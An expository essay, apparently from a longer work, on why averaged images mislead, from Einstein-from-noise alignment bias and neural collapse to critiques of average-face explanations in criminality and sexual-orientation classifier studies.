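In the simplest case, each of d measurements varies independently along a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. By Pythagoras, the squared distance of a member from the mean is the sum of the squares of its d measurements. Each square is 1 on average, so the sum is about d and the distance is about √d. With ten measurements, the distance is a little over 3. With 150,528, it is about 388 and has a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so practically every member lies between 385 and 391 from the mean.

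Few members lie near the mean, even though the bell curve is highest there, because there is far more room further out. The volume within a given distance of the mean grows as that distance to the power d. To be near the mean, a member would have to be near average on nearly all of its measurements at once, as in Daniels's elimination but with 150,528 steps.

Each frame of television static is a mass of light and dark specks, but the average of many frames is an even grey that looks like none of them. The grey is still closer to each frame than any other frame is. Two independent frames are about 549 apart (√2 times 388), while each is only 388 from the mean. An average can therefore have the smallest squared error of any single guess without resembling any of the things that were averaged.

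Unlike pixels in random static, neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, so a real collection varies in far fewer independent ways than each picture has pixels. The figure of 388 is therefore an illustration rather than a property of real photographs. The argument holds as long as the variation is spread over many directions. How much a picture's distance from the average matters to a viewer depends on the size of the variation. If a camera on a tripod takes a thousand pictures of a statue, a little random noise in every pixel makes each picture differ from the average. That difference may be large when summed over all the pixels, but the picture and the average look the same.

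### How alignment can create a picture

Averaging frames of static gives grey only if no one aligns the frames first. The way Galton aligned his portraits only sharpened the eyes, but a more flexible method of alignment can make the average show things that are in none of the pictures.

*Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2024) analyses the best-known demonstration. A researcher has a set of images that contain only noise, but believes that each also contains the same portrait of Einstein, shifted by an unknown amount. The researcher slides each image across the portrait, and pixels that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. At each position, the researcher multiplies the two pictures pixel by pixel and adds up the products to measure how well they match. After moving every image to its best-matching position, the researcher averages them, and a recognizable Einstein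 appears.

The reason is easier to see with a simpler template, a black picture with one white pixel in the centre. A noise image matches this template best when it is shifted so that its brightest pixel is in the centre. In an image of 224 by 224 grey pixels, the brightest of the 50,176 is typically a little over four standard deviations above the mean. After alignment, every image has such a pixel in the centre and random values elsewhere. The average is therefore a bright dot on an even background, even though the original images were only noise. With Einstein's portrait as the template, each noise image is shifted to the position where it happens to look most like Einstein. These chance resemblances add up in the average because they are aligned with the same portrait, while the rest of the noise cancels.

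The average generally resembles the template but is not a copy of it. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase (the position of its crests). Edges and contours depend mainly on the phases. Balanov and colleagues prove that, with standard random noise, the phases of the average converge to those of the template, with a mean squared error that falls in proportion to one over the number of images. The strengths need not converge to the template's, which is why the portrait looks somewhat wrong. The average becomes a scaled copy only in the limit of very large images. For other kinds of noise, the phases may not converge, but the average still correlates positively with the template.

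Collecting more data makes this error worse in one respect, because a larger set of noise images gives a clearer Einstein. Galton's comparison of different batches would not catch the error, because two separate batches of noise aligned to the same template would produce the same face.

The problem has caused a serious dispute in biology. Cryo-electron microscopy works out the shape of a molecule by averaging many extremely noisy images of it. A 2013 paper described the structure of an HIV molecule found this way, and researchers argued in four further papers in the same journal over whether the images had contained the molecule or only noise. Most programs that pick out the molecules in such images also use templates, which adds a second source of bias. Balanov and colleagues note that averaging only the noise images that best match a reference can also reproduce the reference, even without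 shifting them. Galton made a similar selection when he picked out the consumptive men who looked wan, although his photographs contained faces rather than pure noise.

*Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026) extends the analysis from shifting to a family of methods that rotate or reflect the data to fit a template. *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025) extends it to procedures that repeat the alignment and averaging over many rounds. The effect is larger when a method has more freedom in how it aligns the data. The best of two random matches is on average about half a standard deviation better than an ordinary one, the best of ten about one and a half, and the best of 50,000 more than four. Lining up faces by their two pupils leaves comparatively little freedom, so it exaggerates how alike the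 faces are around the eyes but could not produce a face from random noise.

### When a mean is a fair summary

These problems don't matter when the question is about a total. Cournot pointed out that a country's mean grain harvest is useful in itself, because it affects how many people the country can feed. An army that multiplies the average amount of cloth in a uniform by the number of soldiers will order the right amount, even if no soldier is average. A mean always describes the total in this way, but it describes the individual members fairly only under certain conditions.

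The population should have one peak when all the measurements are taken together. Checking a separate graph for each pixel is not enough, as the example of cows facing left and right shows.

The spread should also be small compared with the differences that matter for the question. A spread of 33 millimetres in chest size is unimportant to a painter who wants a plausible soldier, but it matters to a tailor. Quetelet wrote in his preface to the 1842 English edition of *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties* that the limits within which bodily proportions vary are no less interesting than the averages.

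Finally, any relation that makes the parts into a whole must still hold after averaging. Relations that involve only sums always do. Others hold approximately when the spread is small, because any smooth curve is close to a straight line over a short enough stretch. Cournot relied on the same approximation when he calculated how small errors of measurement combine. If one of the two right triangles has shorter sides of 3 and 4 and the other has shorter sides of 3.2 and 3.9, the squares of the averaged shorter sides add up to 25.21 and the square of the averaged longest side is 25.22, so for most purposes the average is a right triangle.

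Astronomers who average many exposures of the same patch of sky can meet all of these conditions if they align the exposures on stars that are clearly visible in each one. Photographs of different cows in different poses meet none of them.

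## When does a class average show what a classifier uses?

An average image may not show what a classifier does with the photographs in a class, even if it describes them accurately. Reading it that way assumes that the network's response to the average photograph equals its average response to the photographs. This is true of a weighted sum, but generally not of a neural network, which applies nonlinear functions to its weighted sums.

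Since a unit outputs zero when its total is negative, two photographs with totals of 3 and −3 give activations of 3 and 0, which average 1.5. The average of the two photographs gives a total of 0, so its activation is 0. For a smooth function f of a single measurement x with mean m, the gap is roughly

average of f(x) − f(m) ≈ ½ × f″(m) × variance of x,

where f″ measures how sharply f curves. The gap disappears if f is a straight line or if all the photographs are the same. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, use the full version of this formula to connect a network's average error with the statistics of its data. Its later terms involve relations among three, four or more pixels at a time.

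### Two classes with the same average

A class average can show nothing of what a classifier uses. Suppose that each picture has two cues, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1, such as the brightness of the left and right halves. The halves match in class A and differ in class B. A classifier can separate the classes with the score |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|.

| Picture | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
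| Class A, both halves light | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Class A, both halves dark | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Class B, left half light | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Class B, right half light | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Average of class A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of class B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the two kinds of picture in each class are equally common, both class averages are the same uniform grey, yet the score classifies every picture correctly. Four ordinary ReLU units are enough to compute the score, since |u| = max(0, u) + max(0, −u).

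Each class is a mixed population, like the cows facing left and right. Neither cue alone distinguishes the classes, because x₁ is +1 in half of each class and so is x₂. Their covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together, does distinguish them, because the product x₁x₂ is always 1 in class A and always −1 in class B. If there are three cues and the class depends on whether their product is 1 or −1, covariances don't distinguish the classes either, because every single cue and every product of two cues averages zero in both classes.

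Belrose and colleagues showed how much of a class its average and covariances capture by making synthetic images that matched both but were otherwise as random as possible. The handwritten digits were clearly recognizable and the house numbers less so, while the CIFAR-10 images looked nothing like the birds, trucks and other things they stood for. Recognizing a bird in a varied set of photographs therefore depends mostly on more complicated relations among pixels. An average image captures even less of what makes a bird recognizable than these synthetic images did, because it leaves out the covariances.

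### A cue that the average leaves out

A class average can also mislead about a classifier that is just a weighted sum. Let y be +1 for one species of animal and −1 for another, and let n be random variation in the light, with a mean of zero. The brightness of the animal's coat depends on the species and the light, so x₁ = y + n. Next to the animal is a grey rock, whose brightness depends only on the light, so x₂ = n.

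The best rule is x₁ − x₂, which equals y exactly and is never wrong. Brightening the rock in a photograph lowers this rule's score by as much as brightening the coat by the same amount raises it. If n follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, a rule that uses the coat alone is right only about 69 percent of the time. However, the average values of (x₁, x₂) are (1, 0) for the first species and (−1, 0) for the second. The two average images differ in the coat and have identical rocks, so a viewer would naturally but wrongly conclude that a classifier following the best rule uses only the coat.

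Statisticians call a variable like the rock's brightness a suppressor. It is unrelated to the label by itself, but it helps remove unwanted variation from another variable that is related to the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may still need the patient's age to predict the disease from a blood pressure reading. In photographs, the lighting, the weather or an object in front of the main one could also be suppressors.

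### Patterns and filters

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues worked out the general relation between averages and weights for recordings of brain activity. In their version of the example, one sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another picks up only the disturbance. They distinguish the pattern (the trace a signal leaves in each measurement) from the filter (the set of weights that extracts the signal from the measurements). For the coat and the rock, the pattern is (1, 0) and the filter is (1, −1).

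Haufe and colleagues prove that, for a single signal, the pattern a is proportional to the filter w multiplied by the covariance matrix Σ of the data:

a ∝ Σw.

The matrix Σ lists the variance of each measurement and the covariance of each pair. If the light has a standard deviation of 2 and the species are equally common, the variance is 5 for the coat's brightness and 4 for the rock's, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying Σ by the filter gives the pattern, which is 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1 for the coat and 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0 for the rock.

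For linear discriminant analysis, a standard linear classifier, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the two class averages. Comparing average images therefore shows where the classes differ in the data, but the classifier's weights also depend on the variation it has to cancel. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the classes differ only on the first of two measurements, yet the best classifier gives the second twice as much weight. The classifier's output correlates with the label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first measurement alone and practically zero for the second.

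They also simulated 100 datasets with 64 sensors in a square grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger disturbance appeared in the upper left and upper right. The classifiers' filters consistently had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. The filters' correlation with the true pattern ranged from 0.44 to 0.76, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for patterns recovered with the formula.

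Haufe and colleagues wanted to stop neuroscientists from reading filters as patterns, a mistake that might lead a surgeon to remove the wrong piece of brain. Someone who reads an average image as an account of a classifier makes the opposite mistake and takes a pattern for a filter. Whether an explanation should mention a suppressor such as the rock depends on what the explanation is for. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats importance given to suppressors as an error. That is reasonable if the explanation is supposed to show where the information about the label is, but an explanation of what the classifier uses has to include the rock.

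The pattern and the filter are the same, apart from their overall size, when multiplying w by Σ changes only its length. This is true of every filter if the measurements are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Haufe and colleagues mention only the lack of correlation, but their formula also requires equal variances, since unequal ones would stretch some entries of w more than others. They add that the channels in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated. The pixels in photographs are correlated too.

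### A cue that the classifier ignores

A cue can also stand out in the average and have no effect on the classifier. Suppose the animal stands beside a pond, and x₃ is the brightness of its reflection. The reflection copies the coat with added noise m from the ripples, so x₃ = x₁ + m. The average reflection differs between the two species exactly as much as the average coat does. But if x₁ and x₃ are the classifier's only inputs, the best weighted sum gives the reflection a weight of zero, because the reflection adds no information about the species beyond what the coat provides.

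Trained networks may also ignore useful cues. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) cites earlier work in which training made networks rely too much on the simplest features that predict the label. If colour alone separates most of the training photographs by class, a network may learn little about shape, even if the class average shows the shape clearly.

How much the average matters also changes during training. If a single unit starts with all its weights at zero and the two classes are equally common, the first training step moves its weights in the direction of the difference between the class averages. In the coat and rock example, this direction is (1, 0), and further training turns the weights towards (1, −1). Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained a single unit on artificial data and found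 that its weights lined up first with the difference between the averages, then with the linear discriminant, which takes covariances into account, and finally with a better rule that depends on more complicated statistics.

They found a similar order in ResNet18, a common image network. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10 and another on artificial images that matched the average and covariance of each CIFAR-10 class but had no other structure. Tested on real images, the two copies were equally accurate for about the first 50 training steps. After that, the copy trained on real images became more accurate than the other.

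Belrose and colleagues tested the effect of averages more directly by editing real photographs. They adjusted each pixel so that its values across one class had the same distribution as in another class. A Pekinese dog edited to match goldfish remained a recognizable dog, but its fur turned reddish. Between roughly 16 and 4,000 training steps, the networks tended to assign such images to the class they had been edited to match. The effect was strongest at about 500 steps and faded later. In fully trained networks, the typical colours of goldfish no longer outweigh the shape of a dog, though colour may still affect the label. Networks in practical use usually train for much longer than 4,000 steps, so a class average describes them less well than a network early in training.

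### Averaging the noise that excites a unit

A class average stays the same through all these changes in the network. Neuroscientists have long used another kind of average that depends on the system under study. They show an animal random noise, record when a nerve cell fires, and average the stimuli that came just before it fired. The equivalent for a unit in a network is an average of many noise images, each weighted by the activation it causes.

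Suppose that each noise pixel varies independently along the same bell curve, with variance 1, and that the unit's response to a noise image s depends only on the output of one filter, u = k·s, where k has length 1. The response is g(u) for some curve g. Rajan and Bialek (2013), in *Maximally Informative "Stimulus Energies" in the Analysis of Neural Responses*, emphasize that it is a theorem, and not just a rule of thumb, that the average then recovers the filter. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, give a geometric reason. Every noise image has a mirror image with the same filter output and everything else reversed. The two are equally likely and cause the same response, so everything except the part along k cancels, and the weighted average is

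average of g(u)s = k × average of u·g(u).

If the unit squares its filter output, g(u) = u² and the factor on the right is the average of u³, which is zero because positive and negative values of u are equally likely. A noise image and its negative excite the unit equally, so they cancel in the average and leave an even grey, although the unit responds to a definite pattern. This happens with complex cells in the visual cortex, which a standard model describes as adding the squared outputs of two filters.

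The covariance of the same noise images, weighted by the response u², recovers the filter. The weighted variance along k is the average of u⁴ divided by the average of u², which is 3 for a bell curve with variance 1. In any direction at right angles to k, the noise is independent of u, so its variance remains 1. The variance therefore stands out only along k, which identifies the filter but not its sign. If a unit squares the outputs of two filters at right angles and adds them, the variance is 2 in every direction in the plane containing both filters, so the method finds the plane but not the individual filters.

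It also shows what the class averages don't in the example of the light and dark halves. If x₁ and x₂ are independent noise, the noise images that the classifier assigns to class A average to zero. But their variance is about 1.64 in the direction in which both halves brighten together and 0.36 in the direction in which one brightens as the other darkens.

Samengo and Gollisch point out that the covariance can also miss a filter. An exponential response curve, for example, shifts the average of the noise but leaves its variance unchanged, so it is best to check both the average and the covariance. The average can also fail without squaring. In a simulation in *Graphics Processing Unit-Accelerated Code for Computing Second-Order Wiener Kernels and Spike-Triggered Covariance*, a cell added the responses of two filters, and the average was a blend that matched neither. Artificial networks also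 contain units with several features. *Fundamental principles of cortical computation* (2016) used 500,000 random images to apply the covariance method to an artificial network, and found several features that excited each of the four units it presents.

Borji and Lin used the averages on whole classifiers. They fed a million noise images to a small network trained on handwritten digits and averaged the images it assigned to each digit. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognize, but they were only 25.8 percent accurate when used as templates to classify real digits. The noise averages of a simpler, linear classifier didn't look like digits at all, yet they were 47.6 percent accurate.

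The method exposed a planted shortcut. Borji and Lin drew a small cross in the corner of half of the zeros in the training set and labelled those zeros as ones. The trained network then labelled every zero with a cross as a one, and its noise averages had a strong mark at the cross's position. An average without a mark would be weaker evidence that a network uses no shortcut, because an average cannot reveal a unit that responds equally to a pattern and its negative. Covariances could reveal such a unit, but Borji and Lin left them to future work. It is also uncertain how well responses to noise predict responses to photographs. When they gave ResNet152, a larger network, a million synthetic images, it assigned none to 564 of its 1,000 classes.

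### When the class average is the rule

For one kind of classifier, the class averages show exactly what it uses. A nearest-mean classifier gives an input x the label of the class whose average μₖ is closest. The squared distance is

‖x − μₖ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2μₖ·x + ‖μₖ‖².

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every class, so the classifier picks the class with the largest value of μₖ·x − ½‖μₖ‖². This value is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and the weights are the class average. The difference between two averages therefore shows how each pixel affects the choice between those classes.

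No rule does better than this one if the classes are equally common and each spreads around its average in the same bell curve, equally wide in every direction. The example with the coat and the rock doesn't meet this condition because the light changes both together. The example with the light and dark halves doesn't meet it either, because class A spreads along one diagonal and class B along the other.

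Training can bring a network's latent space close to meeting the condition, even though photographs don't meet it as pixels. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks from three families on seven image datasets. They kept training after the networks had almost stopped making mistakes on the training images, and examined the vectors that enter the last layer. The vectors of each class gathered ever more tightly around their average. The averages moved to equal distances from their common centre, separated by the widest equal angles possible (about 96 degrees for ten classes). The last layer's weights for each class came to point in the same direction as that class's average, measured from the common centre. On test images, the share of decisions that differed from the nearest-mean rule fell towards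 zero.

Papyan and colleagues named this neural collapse. They also proved that once the vectors have gathered at evenly spaced averages, the best last layer follows the nearest-mean rule. The relation between patterns and filters explains why. When the vectors within each class no longer vary, all the covariance comes from the averages, which are spread equally in every direction they span. Within that space, multiplying by Σ only changes a vector's length, so the filter and the pattern point in the same direction.

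Collapse is a matter of degree, as *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) describes it as provably optimal for standard training objectives, but a network may not reach it. According to *MahaVar* (2026), complete collapse requires long training after the network stops making errors on the training data, although the trend begins earlier. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) explains that a common form of training, which penalizes large weights in the last layer, can drive the training loss towards zero without collapse. Training can avoid the penalty by shrinking those weights and enlarging the vectors that enter the layer, which leaves the class scores unchanged. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) found that the algorithm that adjusts the weights also affects whether collapse emerges.

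A network can collapse its training images but leave test images scattered. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports this for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. This is compatible with the test results of Papyan and colleagues, since a vector can be far from its class average and still be closer to it than to any other class's average. Anyone who wants to treat the averages as the classifier's rule can check how often the nearest-mean rule and the network agree on new photographs.

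### Why this does not justify average images

Even complete neural collapse does not justify averaging pixels. The averages in neural collapse are averages of the network's responses, and because the network is nonlinear, its response to an average image is generally not the average of its responses to the individual images.

The vector a network computes for a class's average image can be far from the average of the vectors for that class's pictures. In the example of the light and dark halves, suppose that the network's last vector is h = (|x₁ + x₂|, |x₁ − x₂|). Every picture in class A gives (2, 0) and every picture in class B gives (0, 2), so the collapse is complete and the nearest-mean rule is always right. But both classes have the same grey average image, which gives (0, 0), a point equally far from the two classes' average vectors.

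The average vector also doesn't correspond to a single picture. An image with two light halves and an image with two dark halves both give (2, 0), so a method that turns the vector back into an image has to produce one of them or a blend. Collapse makes this worse because it removes the differences within a class. If a network recognizes one cow by its head and another by the grass around it, complete collapse gives both photographs the same vector, and their average doesn't show which cue the network used.

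## What happened when average faces were used to explain face classifiers?

Wu and Zhang (2016) found a case in real photographs very similar to the invented example of light and dark halves, where two classes had the same average. In *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images*, they trained a network to tell criminals from other men by their faces, then averaged the faces in each group, much as Galton had done with convicts. The network was right about nine times out of ten, but the two average faces looked almost the same. A year later, a study of sexual orientation produced average faces that looked clearly different, and researchers disagreed about what the differences meant.

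### Two average faces that looked the same

Wu and Zhang used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, without beards or scars. They collected 1,126 from the internet and labelled them non-criminal. They labelled the other 730 criminal. Police had published 330 of these as pictures of wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the other 400. Wu and Zhang cut out each face, shrank it to 80 by 80 grey pixels and gave all the pictures the same mix of light and dark tones. They trained four kinds of classifier and tested them on photographs held back from training. The best, a neural network, was 89.51 percent accurate. Labelling every photograph non-criminal would have been right about 61 percent of the time.

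They then tried to find the typical face of each group by averaging its faces in two ways. One method lined up landmarks such as the corners of the eyes, and the other averaged eigenface descriptions. Each method gave a pair of faces, one per group, that they called "hardly distinguishable".

Wu and Zhang reasonably concluded that nobody should represent a group like this with a single face. They also measured the distances between faces along chains of similar faces. On average, two criminals were furthest apart, a criminal and a non-criminal were closer, and two non-criminals were closest. Wu and Zhang pictured the groups as two clouds of points with the same centre, the criminals' cloud being wider, and inferred that law-abiding people resemble each other more than criminals do. However, the spread of a set of photographs also depends on who took them and how.

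To find more informative averages, they divided each group into clusters. They picked a few faces at random as centres and assigned every other face to the nearest one. They then replaced each centre with the member closest to the rest of its cluster, and repeated the assignment and replacement until the centres stopped changing. They used four clusters for criminals, because the variation within clusters fell quickly up to that number, and three for non-criminals. They averaged each cluster and showed the seven average faces to 50 Chinese students, whose judgements of which looked criminal broadly matched the labels.

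### Photographs from different sources

*The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) argues that the high accuracy came from the design of the experiment. The police had supplied or published every photograph in the criminal group, and every other photograph came from the internet. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly, and a network would learn that difference even if it had nothing to do with the men's faces.

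Bowyer and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two public collections, one of police mugshots and one of everyday photographs. A simple classifier that used only the directions of edges in small image patches told the collections apart with 95.86 percent accuracy. This two-collection design copied a study by Hashemi and Hall, which had reported 97 percent accuracy. When they gave the classifier 689 faces from a third collection, in which they expected practically no convicts, it labelled 63 percent of them criminal. The results show that a difference in source is enough to produce such high accuracy, but they do not show that Wu and Zhang's network relied on one.

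Wu and Zhang had already answered similar objections from earlier critics in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, which they added to their paper. They explained that the police photographs were ordinary ID pictures, not mugshots, and that they had cropped out some men's white collars. But they wrote that organizations such as law firms and real estate companies had taken most of the non-criminals' portraits for their websites. They acknowledged that they could not control for socioeconomic status, and expected that doing so would lower the accuracy. They said it was "a serious oversight" to have accepted court convictions as the truth about who is a criminal.

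People who pose for an employer's website have a reason to look friendly. Wu and Zhang found that the angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth was narrower in the criminals' photographs, and that the upper lip was more curved. A slight smile widens this angle and tends to flatten the lip. Some critics saw hints of a smile in the three non-criminal averages. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smile, only somewhat more relaxed faces, but looking more relaxed is also a difference in expression. Expression may not explain every difference, since the inner corners of the eyes were about 5.6 percent closer together in the criminals' photographs, and a smile would not move them.

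### Random labels and separate clusters

Wu and Zhang's main defence was a control experiment. They randomly relabelled the same photographs and retrained the classifiers, and average accuracy fell to 48 percent, no better than guessing. They reasoned that if the original result had come from overfitting (memorizing accidental details of the training photographs), the classifiers would have separated the random groups too.

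The control makes this explanation unlikely. If test photographs had accidentally been included in the training set, for example, the network could have memorized their random labels and scored well. But shuffling the labels also makes the source of a photograph useless for predicting its label, because each group then contains about 61 percent internet photographs and 39 percent police photographs. Accuracy would fall to about 50 percent whether the network had relied entirely on the source or had found a real difference between criminals' faces and other men's, so the control doesn't show which of these happened.

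Wu and Zhang also added random noise to the photographs to mask any traces of particular cameras. With visible noise, the network's accuracy fell to 76.88 percent. Camera traces are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the noise would not hide a smile or a difference in lighting.

They could have run a more useful test on their own data by training a classifier to tell the criminal group's 330 published photographs from the 400 that the city police supplied. If it had succeeded, it would have shown that photographs with the same label can differ by source in ways a classifier can detect.

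Clustering before averaging can reveal types that a single average blurs together, but it doesn't remove differences between the photo sources. Wu and Zhang clustered each group separately, so all four criminal averages still came from police photographs and all three non-criminal averages from internet photographs. If the internet portraits were generally more relaxed, each non-criminal average would look more relaxed too. The clusters are also weak evidence of natural types, since Galton could sort even a random bundle of portraits into about five groups. The students' judgements show that the averages fit a shared idea of what criminals look like, but the students could have been responding to a tense expression as easily as to the shape of a face.

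### Composites chosen by the model

In 2017, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a model could often tell gay people from straight people in photographs from a dating website. They passed each photograph through VGGFace, a network trained to recognize individual people, and used its output to calculate a score for sexual orientation. Given one gay and one straight person, the model picked out the gay person in 81 percent of pairs of men and 71 percent of pairs of women. With five photographs per person, the figures rose to 91 and 83 percent. Human judges were correct for 61 and 54 percent of pairs.

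Wang and Kosinski then made composites of the faces that the model scored as most and least likely to be gay. *Author Note*, their commentary on the study, last updated in 2022, describes the differences. The composite of gay men had a narrower jaw, a longer nose, a larger forehead and less facial hair than that of straight men. The composite of lesbians had a larger jaw and a smaller forehead than that of straight women. The researchers read these differences as evidence that gay people's faces tend to be atypical of their sex, and noted that this agrees with the theory that prenatal hormones influence sexual orientation. They also saw differences in grooming, such as less eye makeup on the lesbian composite. A shadow on the foreheads of straight men and lesbians suggested baseball caps, which the individual photographs confirmed.

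Unlike class averages, these composites are made from faces selected by the model's scores. That makes them better evidence about the model, since a different model would have led to different faces. But like a class average, a composite shows a pattern rather than a filter, so it includes everything that goes along with a high score, even things that don't contribute to it. If a model responded only to glasses, and people with glasses also tended to hold the camera higher, the composite of its highest-scoring faces would show both the glasses and the effect of the camera angle.

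### Jaws or camera angles

Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, saw mainly differences in presentation in the same composites. They pointed to eyeshadow on the composite straight woman and traces of glasses on the composite gay man and lesbian. They also suggested that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, straight women from above, and gay men and lesbians head-on.

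Camera height changes the apparent proportions of a face because nearer things look larger. If a man holds his phone low, so that his chin is 40 centimetres from the lens and his forehead 42, his chin looks 5 percent larger relative to his forehead than it would if both were equally far away. Nostrils are also easier to see from below, and they were darker in the composite of straight men than in the composite of gay men.

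To test their explanation, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits.

| Difference between the composites | Wang and Kosinski's explanation | Alternative explanation | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gay men have a narrower jaw | Facial shape, perhaps due to hormones | Camera angle | No result on camera angle |
| Gay men have less facial hair | Perhaps hormones | Fashion | Straight men were 35 percent more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache |
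| Straight men have darker skin | Perhaps hormones | Sunlight | Straight men were 29 percent more likely to work outdoors |
| Lesbians wear less eye makeup | Less feminine grooming | Grooming habits | Lesbians used eyeshadow much less than straight women did |

The difference in facial hair was larger among men under 31 and absent among men in their forties, which fits fashion better than a permanent effect of hormones. The survey also showed that grooming habits can help predict women's sexual orientation. In pairs of one lesbian and one straight woman, guessing that the woman with eyeshadow was straight, and tossing a coin if both or neither wore it, was right 63 percent of the time. Adding six questions about things like hair length and lipstick raised accuracy to 70 percent, close to the model's 71 percent from one photograph. Guessing that the taller woman was the lesbian was right only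 51 percent of the time.

This shows that differences in presentation could be enough to explain the model's accuracy for women, but not that the model used them, since two methods can be equally accurate while using different information. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give no comparable figure for men, for whom the model was more accurate. Their evidence for a difference in camera angle came mostly from the composites, and partly from a wedding photographer's advice that shooting from above is flattering.

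Kosinski and Wang answer that the outline of the face alone was enough to classify over 70 percent of men and over 60 percent of women correctly. They also say that VGGFace was designed to focus on fixed features. But holding the camera low also changes the outline. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also cite experiments by the researcher Tom White, who used VGGFace's output to tell happy from neutral expressions correctly 92 percent of the time and to pick out the right-facing heads among 576 test images without a mistake.

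The composites therefore gave each side a hypothesis but could not show which was correct, because a narrow jaw looks the same in an average whether the bones or the camera made it narrow.

### A replication with six altered portraits

*A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, repeated the experiment with 20,910 photographs from dating websites, this time of people from many countries. Leuner used a deep network, a model based only on the positions of facial landmarks, and a new model that received each photograph blurred to a five-by-five grid of coloured squares. Scores are again the share of pairs in which the model picks the right person, so guessing would score 0.5.

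| What the model used | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Whole face, through a deep network | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Positions of facial landmarks | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 25 coloured squares | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The blurred pictures show no eyes, noses or jaws, yet a classifier using them was right for 63 percent of pairs of men and 72 percent of pairs of women. Brightness and colour alone therefore carry much of the information in this collection. Leuner suggests possible causes including skin tone, makeup, professional lighting and differences in how websites process pictures.

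Leuner's photographs have a weaker form of the problem that Bowyer and colleagues found in the criminality studies. All the photographs of straight people came from one website. About 90 percent of the photographs of gay men that Leuner downloaded, and 93 percent of those of gay women, came from two other websites, one for gay men and one for gay women. Any typical difference in colour or lighting between the sites would have helped every model whose input included it.

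Leuner also tested the explanation based on presentation, using pairs of photographs that Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell had taken of themselves. In each pair, one picture imitated the straight stereotype and the other the gay stereotype, with changes to glasses, camera angle, the men's facial hair and the woman's makeup. All three of Leuner's models gave each person the same label in both pictures. Leuner concluded that such changes do not affect the models, and calculated that this much agreement would happen by chance only once in 512 times.

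But the test used only six portraits of three people. The calculation assumes that each model labels every picture by a coin toss, but a model that labelled everyone straight would also have been perfectly consistent. The model that saw only 25 coloured squares also passed, and Leuner acknowledges that the similar lighting, backgrounds and clothing in each pair may have helped it. Leuner also compared only the labels, so the test could have missed a change of glasses that shifted a score considerably without changing the label.

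In a larger test, Leuner balanced the photographs so that half of the gay men and half of the straight men had facial hair. The deep network's score for men fell only from 0.68 to 0.67, so facial hair was not the main source of its accuracy. Balancing glasses gave the same score, but this showed little about the effect of glasses because 20 percent of both gay and straight men in the collection already wore them. Among women, 20 percent of gay women and 4 percent of straight women wore glasses, but too few straight women wore them for Leuner to repeat the test.

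Camera angle had little connection with sexual orientation in these data. The correlation with the head's upward or downward tilt was 0.03 for men and 0.10 for women. This counts against camera angle as the main explanation for Leuner's results, although Leuner had already removed photographs with a tilt of more than 10 degrees.

Leuner made new composites from the 150 highest-scoring and 150 lowest-scoring photographs in each group. As with the original composites, the cause of the differences between the faces was unclear. The gay men had slightly thinner faces and smaller jaws than the straight men, which Leuner notes could come from biology or from small differences in head angle. They also smiled more clearly. The shadow from baseball caps did not appear in the new composites, so that difference was specific to the first collection of photographs.

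### Measuring what the composites suggest

Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, later used photographs of more than a million people to test whether a classifier could tell liberals from conservatives. It was correct for 72 percent of pairs, and for 69 percent when the two people were alike in age, gender and ethnicity. With such a large sample, the result is very unlikely to be a fluke, but it could come from facial shape, expression or the way people take photographs.

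Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen (2023), in *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs*, used composites more carefully. They trained networks to distinguish left-wing from right-wing candidates in Danish local elections using photographs. At first, the network for men was 65 percent accurate, but heat maps showed that it was partly using shirt collars. After the researchers cropped the photographs more tightly, its accuracy fell to 61 percent, the same as that of the network for women.

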